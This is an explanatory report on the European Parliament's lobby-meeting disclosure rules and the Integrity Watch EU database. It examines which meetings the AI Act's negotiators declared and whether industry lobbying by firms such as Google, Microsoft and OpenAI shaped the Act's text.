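# Integrity Watch EU and the lobby meetings disclosed by the AI Act's negotiators in the European Parliament

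## What did the 2019 rule require, and how did Integrity Watch use it?

Integrity Watch EU is a free online database of lobbying in the European Union. Transparency International EU, the Brussels office of the anti-corruption movement Transparency International, launched it in 2014. One section covers the European Parliament, the EU's directly elected assembly. It shows which companies, trade associations, charities and other organisations each Member of the European Parliament (MEP) reports having met, based on entries that MEPs post on the Parliament's website.

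On 31 January 2019, the European Parliament voted to require some of its members to publish their lobby meetings. This was the first mandatory measure of its kind for MEPs, according to Transparency International EU's press release that day, *European Parliament to end secret lobby meetings* (2019). The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, in April 2021, so the two MEPs who led on it, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, had to publish lobby meetings from the start of their work. The rule's detailed terms determine which meetings they had to publish and by when.

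### How a proposal passes through the Parliament

The Commission, the EU's executive, writes the proposals. The Parliament and the Council, which is made up of the member states' governments, amend them and must agree on one text. In the Parliament, the work starts in a committee, which puts one MEP, the rapporteur, in charge. The AI Act had two co-rapporteurs. Under the European Parliament's *Rule 56*, the rapporteur prepares the committee's report and presents it to the full Parliament. For a law, the report is the proposal with the changes the Parliament wants. The committee votes on the rapporteur's draft and then all MEPs vote in plenary, as L24, a Lithuanian news site, explains in a guide to the roles.

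MEPs sit in political groups, which are alliances of like-minded national parties, and the groups can name shadow rapporteurs to follow a report. Shadow rapporteurs propose their group's amendments and look for a compromise that can pass, according to EU Reporter's *Key MEPs to declare meetings with lobbyists*. Rapporteurs and committee chairs also take part in trilogues, the closed negotiations with the Council and the Commission on the final text.

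A lobbyist who wants to narrow a definition or add an exemption therefore has perhaps a dozen MEPs to persuade before the other seven hundred or so look closely at the text. *Rapporteurs in the European Parliament*, a page from AALEP, an association of public policy advocates, describes rapporteurs as "owning" their report and serving as the focal point for stakeholders. Rapporteurs have their own interest in these contacts, because few MEPs start out as experts on the subject and rapporteurs draft from the information they receive.

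### "Should" and "shall"

A revision of the Parliament's Rules of Procedure, its internal rulebook, introduced the obligation. Richard Corbett, the British Labour MEP in charge of the revision, explained in the debate of 30 January 2019 that all MEPs "should" publish their meetings with lobbyists, which he called an important recommendation, while rapporteurs, shadow rapporteurs and committee chairs "shall" publish theirs, meaning that they have to (verbatim record: European Parliament, *Emendi tar-Regoli ta' Proċedura tal-Parlament*, 2019).

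The binding sentence, which Transparency International EU's *Explanatory on Methodology and Disclaimer* reproduces, is that holders of those posts "shall, for each report, publish online all scheduled meetings with interest representatives" within the scope of the Transparency Register. "Interest representative" is EU language for a lobbyist, and the Transparency Register is the EU's public list of organisations that seek to influence its laws and policies. The Parliament's own summary of the reform, the European Parliament's *EP Rules of Procedure*, numbers the provision 11a. It later became Rule 11(3), and it read almost word for word the same in the rulebook that the European Parliament (2023) had in force that May, in the middle of the work on the AI Act. (The summary also has all MEPs "having to" publish their meetings. That is a mistake, since the text has "should".)

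Resistance came from the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the largest group. Rainer Wieland complained that the rule would turn MEPs into bookkeepers of their own work and cast suspicion even on a handshake in the street. Paulo Rangel saw voyeurism in it. Max Andersson, a Swedish Green, answered that only planned meetings counted, and that anyone who wanted to keep a lift encounter off the record should avoid booking a meeting in a lift. Věra Jourová, speaking for the Commission, had the opposite complaint: publication alone fell short of the principle the Commission wanted, under which unregistered lobbyists get no meeting at all. Even Jo Leinen, a German Social Democrat who backed the text, thought that binding every MEP would take a law and could not be done in the Rules of Procedure. (In 2023 the Parliament bound every MEP through its Rules of Procedure.)

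The EPP obtained a secret ballot on the disputed clauses, which the European Parliament's *Minutes* (2019) list as the second and third parts of Amendment 20. A change to the rulebook needs a majority of all MEPs, present or not, so the clause needed 376 votes. It received 380, with 224 against and 26 abstentions, according to Democracy International's *Big win for civil society* (2019). The revision as a whole passed by 496 to 114, with about half as many votes against. According to AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, the new duty began on 2 July 2019, when the next Parliament first sat.

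### What a rapporteur had to publish, and when

Under the 2019 rule, a rapporteur on a digital law who had breakfast, by appointment, with a software trade association to discuss that law had to publish the meeting. This applied even if the association had never joined the Transparency Register, because the test was whether it fell within the register's scope. DW's *EU votes for more transparency in dealing with lobbyists* (2019) and other news reports at the time referred to "registered lobbyists", which is too narrow. If the rapporteur then fell into conversation with a chipmaker's lobbyist on the way to the committee room, for example, she did not have to publish that conversation because it was not scheduled.

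At eleven her assistant meets a consultancy in her place. That meeting goes unrecorded too, because the rules did not cover parliamentary assistants or the political groups' policy advisers, although lobbyists seek out both, as Teixeira, Hinds and Pearson (2022) pointed out in *The Elephant in the Room*. In the afternoon she sees a bank about a different law, on which she has no role. Her duty to publish applies only "for each report" she works on, so for this meeting she is an ordinary MEP, who "should" publish but does not have to. Finally, she meets a diplomat from a non-EU embassy. She need not report that meeting either, because the rule did not cover foreign officials until the Parliament's 2023 reform.

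She also has plenty of time to publish her meetings. The deadlines come from a Parliament FAQ quoted by Transparency International EU. Meetings held before the committee vote have to be online by that vote, and later ones by the plenary vote. If a meeting falls too close to a vote to be declared beforehand, she has until the end of the following week, which Teixeira and colleagues read as one week at most. So a meeting in January, on a report that reaches its committee vote in November, can stay unpublished for ten months. By then it is too late for a rival organisation or a journalist to respond before the committee settles its text. The delay can be longer during trilogues, which may run for months without a vote in the Parliament. On a literal reading of the deadlines, meetings from that stage need not be published until the vote on the final text.

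If she had published nothing, she would probably have faced no penalty. The European Parliament's *Amendments to Parliament's Rules of Procedure* (2024), which prints the old rules beside the 2023 changes, shows that the President could punish serious breaches of Rule 10, which covered matters such as disrupting sittings and harassment, and breaches of other rules that expressly provided for a penalty. Rule 11 provided for none. The old code of conduct did invite rapporteurs to name the outside interests they had consulted, in the explanatory statement to their report, but this was voluntary.

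Outsiders could hardly check compliance with the rule either. Kergueno (2020), in *MEPs have published over 8,000 lobby meetings*, complained that there was no central list of the MEPs covered by the rule at any given time. Committee chairs were easy to identify, but after a year only 16 of the 22 had published meetings linked to reports.

The other six gave a reporter their explanations, which appeared in EUobserver's *EU parliament chairs explain missing lobbyist meetings*. Cristian Bușoi, who chaired the industry committee, an obvious target for lobbyists, seemed somewhat unaware of the rule and promised to publish everything. Maria Arena's office blamed staff changes. The offices of Antonio Tajani and Dolors Montserrat denied any meetings with lobbyists, and that of Juan Fernando López Aguilar, whose civil liberties committee later shared the lead on the AI Act, said such meetings happened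 "very seldom". Lucia Ďuriš Nicholsonová admitted to one meeting, about police access to communications data, with a "service provider" she did not name. She added that no vote had yet taken place, which was a valid answer under the deadlines. An empty page could therefore mean that an MEP had met nobody, had not yet reached the deadline, or had broken the rule, and readers could not tell which.

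### From an MEP's page to the database

All of this also applies to Integrity Watch's data, because the database copies the meetings that MEPs enter on their pages of the Parliament's website. Integrity Watch EU describes the data on its information page as "entirely self-reported". It declines responsibility for their accuracy and asks researchers to check any finding against the original.

The table in Integrity Watch EU's *Parliament meetings* lists each entry's number and date, the host (the MEP), the host's political group and country, the committee, the role, the subject and the lobbyists. Users can filter by group, country and committee, and choose between the 2019–24 Parliament and the current one. The role column is especially useful for the AI Act because it indicates whether an MEP met someone as rapporteur or shadow rapporteur, and so whether the rule's "shall" or "should" applied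 to the meeting.

There are no columns for how long a meeting lasted or what the lobbyist asked for. The law's procedure number is also missing, so anyone looking for AI Act meetings has to search the subject descriptions, and many MEPs wrote descriptions too vague to identify the law. Porche (2025), in *MEPs and their lobby meetings, one year in*, found "exchange of views" among the most common subjects in the current Parliament, followed by plain "exchange" in several languages. Teixeira and colleagues found many meetings with no committee attached and others listed under more than one, so the committee totals add up to more than the number of meetings.

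Transparency International EU launched the MEP meetings tool at the end of June 2020, with the 8,310 meetings that MEPs had published by 19 June. People still cite the 32% figure from Agence Europe's *Only 32% of MEPs reported meetings with lobbies*, but Kergueno, writing for Transparency International EU, counted 259 of 704 MEPs, or 37%.

At the launch, 78% of the meetings were labelled by MEPs as voluntary, outside any specific report. Only about 1,800 entries came under the obligation. MEPs chose whether to publish the rest, and their choices differed by political group. In the Greens, 91% of MEPs had published at least one meeting, compared with 57% in the liberal Renew group and 8% in the far-right Identity and Democracy group. Ranking MEPs or groups by their number of meetings would therefore have measured willingness to publish at least as much as exposure to lobbyists.

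At first Transparency International EU planned to refresh the data monthly. In April 2025 it relaunched the site with automatic daily updates for nearly all of its tools (Kergueno, 2025, *New data, more corporate access*). The change matters because MEPs can add old meetings at any time, so every count is a snapshot. Teixeira and colleagues, for example, used data collected on 12 September 2022, so their figures omit any 2021 meeting that an MEP declared after that date.

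### One organisation, many names

Integrity Watch joins each of the Commission's meetings to the lobbyist's entry in the Transparency Register, which gives the type of organisation, its head office, its spending and its memberships. It does not do this for MEPs' meetings, and Integrity Watch EU attributes this to a lack of integration on the Parliament's side. MEPs can pick an organisation from the register when they log a meeting, but they can also type in any name. In the 2020 data, Kergueno found one business association under eight different names, some with typos.

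Transparency International EU has the same problem with its own meetings. Its official register name is "Transparency International liaison office to the EU", but MEPs have also logged it as "Transparency International EU", "Transparency EU", "TI Europe" and "Transparency International". A program that looks for exact matches will count this as five organisations and undercount the real one. A looser match can overcount it, because "Transparency International" could also mean the movement's secretariat in Berlin or one of its hundred-odd national chapters. A name that matches nothing might be a misspelt registered company or a lobbyist who never registered. MEPs may still meet unregistered lobbyists, and a watchdog would most like to find those meetings.

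This has improved only slowly. In June 2025 Porche reported that MEPs still logged around half of meetings as free text. A year later Kergueno (2026), in *Who really has the EU's ear*, found that only slightly over half of MEPs used the official names. These two figures don't show a trend, because the first counts meetings and the second counts MEPs. It is still possible to get results by cleaning up the names, and Porche reports that 14 of the 20 organisations with the most meetings represent commercial interests. But cleaning up the names requires judgement, so two careful people may get different totals for the same company.

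Kergueno's 2026 article introduced a new section of Integrity Watch devoted to the lobbyists themselves. It organises the register's entries (17,269 in late April 2026) so that users can see what kind of interest an organisation represents, which policies it says it follows and which networks it belongs to. Combined with the Commission's meetings, the entries already show that 500 organisations account for 47% of all those meetings since December 2024. Kergueno writes that the inconsistent names make an equally clear overview extremely difficult for the Parliament.

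A researcher working on the AI Act can use the new section to find which associations a technology company belongs to, and then search the MEPs' meetings for each association under every spelling they can think of. The section updates daily, so it describes an organisation as it is now, several years after most of the AI Act meetings took place. It also repeats the register's oddities. Organisations may give a subsidiary's address as their base, so the register lists Google as Irish and the Chinese carmaker BYD as Dutch.

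## Which meetings did the AI Act's lead negotiators disclose?

The 2019 rule applied to fourteen MEPs because of their roles in the AI Act: the co-rapporteurs, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, and twelve shadow rapporteurs. No known published source gives the total number of meetings that Benifei or Tudorache declared on the Act. The evidence on the shadow rapporteurs is also incomplete, but it includes a notable entry by Axel Voss.

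### Two committees, fourteen negotiators

The Parliament first sent the proposal to its Internal Market committee, in June 2021. Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, led the work there, and an early version of the Parliament's briefing, *Artificial intelligence act*, lists five shadow rapporteurs beside him. Minutes from the European Parliament (2021) show that committees were still disputing control of the proposal on 1 December. Civil Liberties had decided to ask for the joint procedure, in which two committees write one report together, and Legal Affairs was challenging for the lead. Schyns (2023), in *The lobbying ghost in the machine*, dates the appointment of Benifei and Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, as co-rapporteurs to December 2021. Schyns wrote for Corporate Europe Observatory, a research and campaign group that opposes corporate influence over EU policy.

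The date affects what each man had to declare. Benifei had already been working as rapporteur, at least provisionally. Tudorache had not, so for the first seven months after the Commission's proposal he was an ordinary MEP on this file and did not have to publish his meetings about it.

*Artificial intelligence act* (Madiega, 2021), a version of the same briefing updated in 2024, lists all twelve shadow rapporteurs by political group but not by committee. Comparing the two versions gives the committee for most of them. Those on the early list worked for the Internal Market committee, and those added later presumably joined with the Civil Liberties committee. The comparison doesn't show which committee each shadow rapporteur from the far-right Identity and Democracy group (ID) worked for, because the early list includes nobody from that group.

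| Political group | Internal Market | Civil Liberties |
|---|---|---|
| EPP (centre-right) | Deirdre Clune | Axel Voss |
| S&D (centre-left) | Brando Benifei, co-rapporteur | Petar Vitanov |
| Renew (liberal) | Svenja Hahn | Dragoș Tudorache, co-rapporteur |
| Greens/EFA | Kim van Sparrentak | Sergey Lagodinsky |
| ECR (conservative) | Kosma Złotowski | Rob Rooken |
| ID (far right) | Jean-Lin Lacapelle or Jaak Madison | Jean-Lin Lacapelle or Jaak Madison |
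| The Left | Kateřina Konečná | Cornelia Ernst |

The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), a page that tracks the legislation's progress, lists Voss in a second role, as rapporteur for Legal Affairs, one of the committees that contributed opinions.

### No totals for Benifei or Tudorache

Any AI Act meetings that the co-rapporteurs declared between 2021 and 2024 should appear on their pages of the Parliament's website and on Integrity Watch, but a count is missing. Schyns and, later, Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* used data from Parltrack, an independent project that copies the Parliament's web data into files for analysis. Both sorted MEPs' meetings on AI by type of lobbyist, but their main results cover the Parliament as a whole. Utrecht University's *Lobbying in Europe* offers a dataset of meetings published since 2019, but its page gives no totals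 for individual MEPs. Padeiro's *Lobbying in the European Union's AI Act* (2024), a Lisbon master's dissertation, covers five big technology companies' lobbying of the Council instead. MP of the Week's *Brando BENIFEI* lists his declared meetings individually, but only from July 2024, the month after lawmakers signed the Act.

So the number and dates of the co-rapporteurs' AI Act meetings remain unclear, as does the split between companies, trade associations, civil society groups and researchers. MEPs as a whole had recorded about a thousand meetings on AI by January 2023, but the figures for all MEPs can't stand in for the co-rapporteurs' own, because lobbyists have more reason to approach a rapporteur than an ordinary member, and a rapporteur may well meet a different mix of people. The lack of a total is not evidence that either man failed to declare meetings, since each may have declared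 every one without anyone adding them up.

Anyone adding up the meetings would need to take some care, because Benifei's labels vary. MP of the Week lists several of his later meetings simply as "IA", the Italian abbreviation for AI. They would also have to decide whether to include a meeting on "digital policy".

The public record of what the two men wrote is much fuller than the record of whom they met. Parltrack's *Activities of Dragoş TUDORACHE related to 2021/0106(COD)*, which uses the AI Act's procedure number, lists 361 amendments under his name. Parltrack's *Activities of Brando BENIFEI related to 2021/0106(COD)* lists 254. One of Tudorache's amendments, dated 13 June 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, covered AI systems that write complex text which falsely appears to be human work. It would have classed them as high-risk, and so subject to strict requirements, unless a human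 reviewed the text and someone took legal responsibility for it. In March 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, the co-rapporteurs proposed much the same thing with systems like ChatGPT in mind. The public record shows the 2022 amendment's wording and date, but not whom Tudorache had talked to beforehand, which meeting declarations ought to show.

### Voss and SME Europe, field by field

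On 7 September 2022, Axel Voss, a German member of the EPP, met SME Europe, an organisation for small and medium-sized enterprises. The entry appears in an extract of meeting data from Transparency International EU.

The meeting took place three months after MEPs filed their amendments and eight months before the committees adopted their report. SME Europe was too late to get its own amendment into that round, but it could still hope to influence which compromises Voss accepted from the other groups.

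Three fields identify the host, Voss, by name, political group and country. The committee field contains "LIBE", the abbreviation for Civil Liberties, and the role field contains "Shadow rapporteur". Those two entries show that Voss had to publish the meeting and that he held it as a negotiator on the main report, not for Legal Affairs. The subject is "AI Act", and the last field names the organisation.

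The entry doesn't show who came for SME Europe, who asked for the meeting, which articles they discussed, whether Voss received any documents or what he thought of the arguments. It also has no field for the publication date, so a reader can't tell whether he posted it the next morning or the following spring. Under the deadlines, he could have waited until the committee vote in May 2023.

Voss had declared three earlier meetings with SME Europe about AI, all as an ordinary member. The first, in April 2020, a year before the Commission's proposal, was on "Artificial Intelligence" and included the Center for Data Innovation and the Brussels office of CLAIRE. He gave the same subject for a meeting with SME Europe alone on 24 June 2021, and "AI in the Health Sector" for another on 14 December 2021. The proposal was two months old by the June meeting, so it probably came up, but the entry doesn't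 establish that it did. Whether "Member" was the right label for the December meeting depends on whether he had become shadow rapporteur by then.

Searching this extract for "AI Act" therefore returns one meeting between Voss and SME Europe, while searching for AI in general returns four. The difference is partly to Voss's credit, because he seems to have had no obligation to publish the other meetings.

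An organisation's name may also not show who supports it. Schyns describes a complaint by three MEPs to the Parliament's president about "covert misleading ways" of influencing the earlier Digital Services Act. They suspected groups with Big Tech funding that claimed to represent small firms, among them SME Connect, which is a different organisation from SME Europe. Asked about SME Connect's role in the AI Act, Voss replied that it was a discussion network with no position of its own and that it gave MEPs no written input. He added that some big technology companies belonged to its "Friends of SMEs" network, as the Transparency Register showed. His answer doesn't bear on the September meeting, but it shows that a reader would have to check the Register to learn who supports an organisation, because the meeting entry has no place for that information.

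### Late and empty records

Schyns also reports that some unnamed MEPs who had to publish their meetings did so only after Corporate Europe Observatory contacted them. Lacapelle and Madison, the ID shadow rapporteurs, had declared no meetings even after the organisation approached them. (Parltrack's *1 Shadow reports of Jaak MADISON related to 2021/0106(COD)* lists him as a shadow rapporteur for the committees' report.) No ID member had declared a meeting on AI, which Schyns calls "highly doubtful".

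It was too early to say whether this breached the rule. Parltrack collected the data on 16 January 2023, and the committees adopted their report in May, so the deadline was still months away. The MEPs who published after a reminder may still have met the Parliament's deadline, though their disclosures came late for anyone trying to follow the negotiations. Judging Lacapelle and Madison fairly would require checking their pages after the May vote, three months after Schyns's report came out.

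Schyns's doubt that they had met nobody is reasonable, since hundreds of organisations were lobbying MEPs on AI and an email asking for a meeting takes little effort to send. But lobbyists with limited time focus on MEPs whose votes matter, and the Parliament adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, so the other groups hardly needed ID's support. Very few ID members had published lobby meetings by 2020, so the two blank pages don't show whether the group's negotiators met lobbyists.

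### Contacts outside the log

According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Kim van Sparrentak, the Dutch Green who followed the Act for the Internal Market committee, said that OpenAI gave her a presentation on what ChatGPT could do. She said the company assured her that it was doing all it could to make AI safe, but also called for "flexibility". In March 2023 she met members of Microsoft's ethics team, who pushed for voluntary commitments instead of mandatory ones. The log would show only the date, company and subject of each conversation.

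Her account gives only one side, and her group, the Greens, wanted strict rules and had proposed treating any AI system with undetermined uses as high-risk. But her account fits what Microsoft told the Commission that same month, when it asked for rules focused on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology". The two requests differ, though both would have left developers of general-purpose AI with fewer binding duties. Corporate Europe Observatory got the minutes of the Commission meeting through a freedom of information request. MEPs are not subject to such requests about their meetings, so outsiders learn what lobbyists told them only if someone who was there talks.

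Schyns notes that Benifei and Voss both took part in a session sponsored by Google at the news outlet Politico's "AI & Tech" summit in April 2022. Marian Croak, a Google vice-president, argued there that general-purpose models should not have to meet the rules for high-risk systems. In Google's view, the companies that adapted a model for a risky task should have to meet those rules instead. MEPs still had about two months to file their amendments.

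The event shows that Google could pay to present its case with two negotiators present, but not that either of them spoke to Croak privately or was persuaded. Benifei later co-sponsored the proposal to class systems like ChatGPT as high-risk, which was close to the opposite of what Croak wanted. Voss objected that the proposal "would make numerous activities high-risk that are not risky at all", but an EPP member could easily have held that view without Google's influence. It also isn't obvious that a public panel is a "scheduled meeting" that an MEP would have to declare.

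Tudorache's trip to Washington in September 2023 is a clearer case of contact that the log was not meant to cover. The rule did not yet apply to foreign officials, so he could have left out the whole trip and still complied. In Axios' *An EU lawmaker reflects on a trip to Washington* (2023), he said he was trying "to cover all bases" by meeting people in Congress who worked on AI, as well as the White House and the State Department. On earlier visits, he said, he had been trying to explain the EU's approach. The trilogues were under way, and in August the US government had sent European policymakers suggested edits to the text. One would have required the experts who check foundation models (the models on which applications like ChatGPT run) to be only "sufficiently" independent.

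Both co-rapporteurs also talked about the negotiations in public. In an interview with Visser (2023) that March, Tudorache discussed why the talks in the Parliament were difficult and how he wanted to define AI, which determines what systems the Act covers. In Credo AI's *Insights from Co-Rapporteurs*, he and Benifei give an update on the trilogues at an event held by Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. IAPP's *The EU AI Act* comes from a conversation between Tudorache and the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, in his Brussels office around the time of its 2022 congress in the city. He also appeared at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, for CSIS's *The European Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence with MEP Dragos Tudorache*.

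These were open occasions, and a published interview is more informative than a log entry, but they are hard to classify. An hour in an MEP's office with an association can be journalism, lobbying or both, and under the 2019 rule the MEP decides which. Benifei has since logged two meetings with CSIS, both in spring 2025, one under "IA" and the other under "EU Digital and AI policies".

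## Who got meetings on AI in the Parliament, and did access shape the law?

Companies and trade associations had 56% of the meetings on AI that MEPs had declared by January 2023, and two-thirds of those declared for roughly the first nine months of that year. It is much harder to establish whether the meetings changed the AI Act. The Parliament dropped a plan that the companies disliked, but it also adopted duties for them that the Commission had not proposed. The most direct evidence of lobbyists getting their way comes from Paris and Berlin, where the Parliament's disclosure rule doesn't apply.

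Both percentages come from Corporate Europe Observatory, which worked from Parltrack's copy of the Parliament's data and not from Integrity Watch.

### A thousand meetings

For the first count, Schyns started with the 35,287 meetings that Parltrack had collected by 16 January 2023. Schyns kept those whose title or related file mentioned artificial intelligence, in any language, and those whose entry mentioned AIDA, a temporary Parliament committee on AI. That left 1,012 meetings with 551 lobbyists, whom Schyns sorted by type using public information.

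| Type of lobbyist | Meetings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 391 | 39% |
| Trade associations | 174 | 17% |
| Public bodies and governments | 154 | 15% |
| Civil society | 130 | 13% |
| Academia and think tanks | 127 | 13% |
| Unclassified | 36 | 4% |

The first two rows add up to 565 business meetings, or 56% of the total. All six rows add up to exactly 1,012, even though some meetings, such as Voss's in April 2020, included more than one type of lobbyist. So either each meeting was assigned a single type, or each lobbyist at a meeting was counted separately, in which case there were fewer than 1,012 actual meetings.

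Google had the most meetings, with 28, followed by the consumer group BEUC with 18, Microsoft with 14, Siemens with 12, the digital rights network EDRi with 11 and Meta with 10. Bosch, Huawei, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch and DOT Europe, an association with Big Tech companies on its board, had nine each. The seven business organisations on that list had only 91 of the 565 business meetings. Most of the rest were with organisations that met an MEP once or a few times.

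Nielsen's Aalborg University thesis, *Ressourcer & Adgang*, covers MEPs' meetings on all subjects from mid-2019 to the end of 2022. Companies, business associations, trade unions and NGOs had about the same number of meetings per organisation, but organisations with more money had more. If AI followed the same pattern, business could have reached its 56% majority by sending more and richer organisations, without MEPs favouring companies over NGOs.

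The political groups differed sharply in the meetings they disclosed. The EPP and Renew accounted for 61% of the industry meetings and 23% of those with civil society, while the Greens and the Left accounted for 13% and nearly half. Based on the totals in the table, the EPP and Renew had about eight industry meetings for every civil society meeting, and the Greens and the Left had roughly equal numbers of each. Some groups publish more of their meetings than others, but that could explain such different ratios only if MEPs were also choosing which kind of meeting to publish.

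### Meetings on AI, not on the AI Act

The data don't support the claim in a PYMNTS article, apparently in Corporate Europe Observatory's own words, that the total represents "at least 565 meetings between MEPs and business interests on the AI Act". The data go back to 2019, two years before the Commission proposed the Act, and the search picked up meetings on AI of any kind. For example, Voss declared four meetings with SME Europe, but only one of the entries mentions the Act. Meetings linked to AIDA may not have been about the Act either, since that committee studied AI in general and had no law to amend.

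The search also misses meetings about the Act that an MEP logged as "exchange of views" without naming the file. The true number could therefore be higher or lower than 565, so "at least" is wrong. In a November 2023 press release, Corporate Europe Observatory again counted meetings on AI in general as meetings on the Act when it described 66% of MEPs' meetings "on the AI Act" that year as corporate.

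### The rush of March 2023

The second count uses data from 12 October 2023. MEPs had by then declared 12,924 meetings for the year, and Corporate Europe Observatory classed 277 of them as about AI. Business had 185 of those 277, and civil society had about one in ten. OpenAI, a newcomer among the top lobbyists, had seven.

MEPs listed 67 of the meetings as taking place in March, the month the co-rapporteurs proposed classing systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. The American Chamber of Commerce had seven meetings that month, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had four each. The timing suggests that the proposal prompted much of the lobbying, which is a reason to be cautious about concluding that the lobbying shaped the law.

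The year's total had reached 225 meetings by the Parliament's vote in June, but only 52 more followed in the next four months. Summer explains some of the drop, and the late deadlines for declaring meetings held during trilogues may also have contributed. Lobbyists had also turned to the Commission, where senior officials recorded 97 meetings on AI in 2023, 84 of them with business.

Business's share probably rose, as Corporate Europe Observatory says in comparing its figures of 56% and two-thirds, but the two counts aren't quite comparable. The second search no longer looked for AIDA, and it covers a few months of hard bargaining, whereas the first covers several years.

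### The case that lobbying worked

General-purpose AI is the best place to test for influence, because the companies' position was clear and the groups' amendments are public. Microsoft shared Google's view that the duties belonged with whoever adapted a model for a risky task. In June 2022 the political groups proposed the following:

| Political group | Proposal for general-purpose AI | Amendments |
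|---|---|---|
| Greens/EFA and The Left | High-risk whenever a system's uses are undetermined | 1415, 1424, 1455 |
| EPP | A limited assessment covering risk management, data governance, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 1976 |
| Renew | Original developers meet only the rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 404 |
| ECR | No duties for general-purpose systems as such | 2284 |

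Schyns points out that the groups that met industry most were the ones that wanted lighter duties. Renew's justification, about the roles of the "various actors" who build and deploy AI, resembled the companies' language.

There are also reasons to expect companies to have an advantage. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) names three conditions that make it easier for an industry to shape regulation to suit its interests, all of which are present in AI: rapid innovation, companies that know more than their regulators, and concentrated resources. An MEP's assistant told Schyns that Microsoft has an office a hundred metres from the Parliament and meets people there regularly, so it already has the connection when a bill arrives.

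The match is imperfect, however. The EPP's amendment included data governance and transparency rules, and in July 2022 Google told the Commission that such rules would be "difficult or impossible to meet in practice" for general-purpose systems. The ECR came closest to what the companies wanted, but it wasn't one of the two groups that dominated the industry meetings. Svenja Hahn and her Renew colleagues wrote that their text followed a proposal by the Council, so they could have got the idea there, though companies were lobbying the Council too.

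The timing also makes it hard to tell whether the companies influenced the amendments. Google's paper came a month after the amendments, and the open letters from Microsoft and the software association BSA came that autumn. These documents show that the companies agreed with some MEPs, but not that the companies spoke first. Croak's speech in April 2022 came before the amendments, and private meetings may have too.

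Corporate Europe Observatory also argues that the Parliament's text became softer after the rush of meetings in March 2023. The version MEPs adopted in June no longer treated general-purpose AI as high-risk by default. It created a separate category, foundation models, with a shorter list of duties.

Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, found a closer match between lobbying and the law's text. In a seven-page paper sent to EU officials in September 2022, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk. It asked them to scrap an amendment, much like Tudorache's of June 2022, on output that could pass as human, and to make exceptions for uses such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions. The text Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and exempted systems that merely assist human decisions. "They got what they asked for," said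 Sarah Chander of EDRi. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

A request for a specific change, followed by that change, is better evidence of influence than a count of meetings. But OpenAI sent the paper to the Commission and the Council. Perrigo obtained it from the Commission, and it does not show whether or how the request reached the MEPs who dropped the wording. Some of those MEPs had their own objections to the high-risk label.

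The June text was softer than the March plan but much stricter than the February draft, so whether it counts as soft also depends on the starting point. The Commission's proposal left out general-purpose AI. In February 2023 the Parliament's working draft set the issue aside, and Schyns concluded that "the lobby blitz generated the desired results". In June, after the busiest month of lobbying in the second count, MEPs voted to make developers of foundation models address foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy. Developers of generative models would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on. A Stanford University study found that developers largely fell short of these requirements, so they would have had to change their practices.

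Google and Meta did not answer Schyns's requests for comment, and Microsoft said it was "unable to accommodate" one. BSA replied, arguing that companies mostly use general-purpose AI for low-risk purposes and that the proposed duties would burden small developers as well as large ones. An MEP could accept that argument without having been captured by lobbyists, and even ten meetings would not guarantee that she accepted it.

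### Who agreed with whom beforehand

MEPs and lobbyists may also meet because they already agree. Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues tested this in *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament* (2023). They used language models to score how closely each MEP in the 2014–19 Parliament agreed with each of 2,558 associations, unions and NGOs, based on the MEPs' speeches and amendments and the organisations' position papers. They then compared the scores with the meetings that re-elected MEPs declared after 2019, using Integrity Watch's data.

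The best method scored pairs of MEPs and organisations that had declared a meeting higher than pairs that hadn't 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guesswork. Since the MEPs' words came before the meetings, this suggests that at least some of the agreement between them and the organisations did too. But a crude measure of activity (the number of amendments an MEP had tabled multiplied by the number of position papers an organisation had published) reached 72%, which makes the result less impressive.

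Technology associations' positions were closest to those of right-leaning groups, as the AI meetings would suggest. The study left out individual companies such as Google and OpenAI. Suresh and colleagues also warn that agreement alone doesn't show influence.

MEPs can also have sympathies that predate their election. According to *Reverse Revolving Doors*, 28% of the MEPs elected between 2004 and 2019 had previously worked for an interest group. MEPs also decide whose meeting requests to accept. In The Parliament Magazine's *5 things to know about U.S. lobbying in Brussels*, Kergueno says the EPP attracts US companies partly because it holds key committee seats. But the S&D is also very large and has much less contact with Big Tech, which Kergueno attributes to "a bit of a choice of who to engage with". Kergueno was describing the current Parliament, but MEPs had the same choice in 2022.

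None of this shows that meetings are harmless. *Firm Lobbying in the European Union* links companies' meetings with the Commission to larger Commission grants and argues, using statistical methods designed to separate cause from coincidence, that the lobbying helped to produce them. A grant has one recipient and a known value, so the effect of lobbying is far easier to isolate than it is in a law that three institutions rewrote over more than two years. Even when a meeting doesn't change a sympathetic MEP's mind, lobbyists can give her arguments or ready-made wording to use on colleagues.

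### Paris, Berlin and the final text

In March 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) turned its attention from MEPs to national governments. It argued that two European start-ups, France's Mistral AI and Germany's Aleph Alpha, had "tipped the scales" through their governments. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. In its lobbying papers, the company insisted that the law should regulate applications, not models, and the German government took up this argument.

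Mistral's main lobbyist was Cédric O, who had said "we need more regulation" in 2022, when he was France's digital minister. Stanislas Polu, founder of another French start-up, wrote after a dinner with President Macron that he had said something one week and watched Macron make an announcement based on it the next. Polu's account comes about as close as any of the evidence to showing that access turned directly into policy, but it involves no MEP.

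The French and German governments also had their own reasons to oppose regulation, since both wanted a national AI industry. In April 2023, German economy ministry officials were recommending that the ministry make itself more visible on AI. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) describes Macron as lobbying openly for exemptions that would help Mistral. When France, Germany and Italy opposed any regulation of foundation models that autumn, the Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting. At that point the negotiators, whose contacts with lobbyists the 2019 rule was meant to expose, were defending the stricter text.

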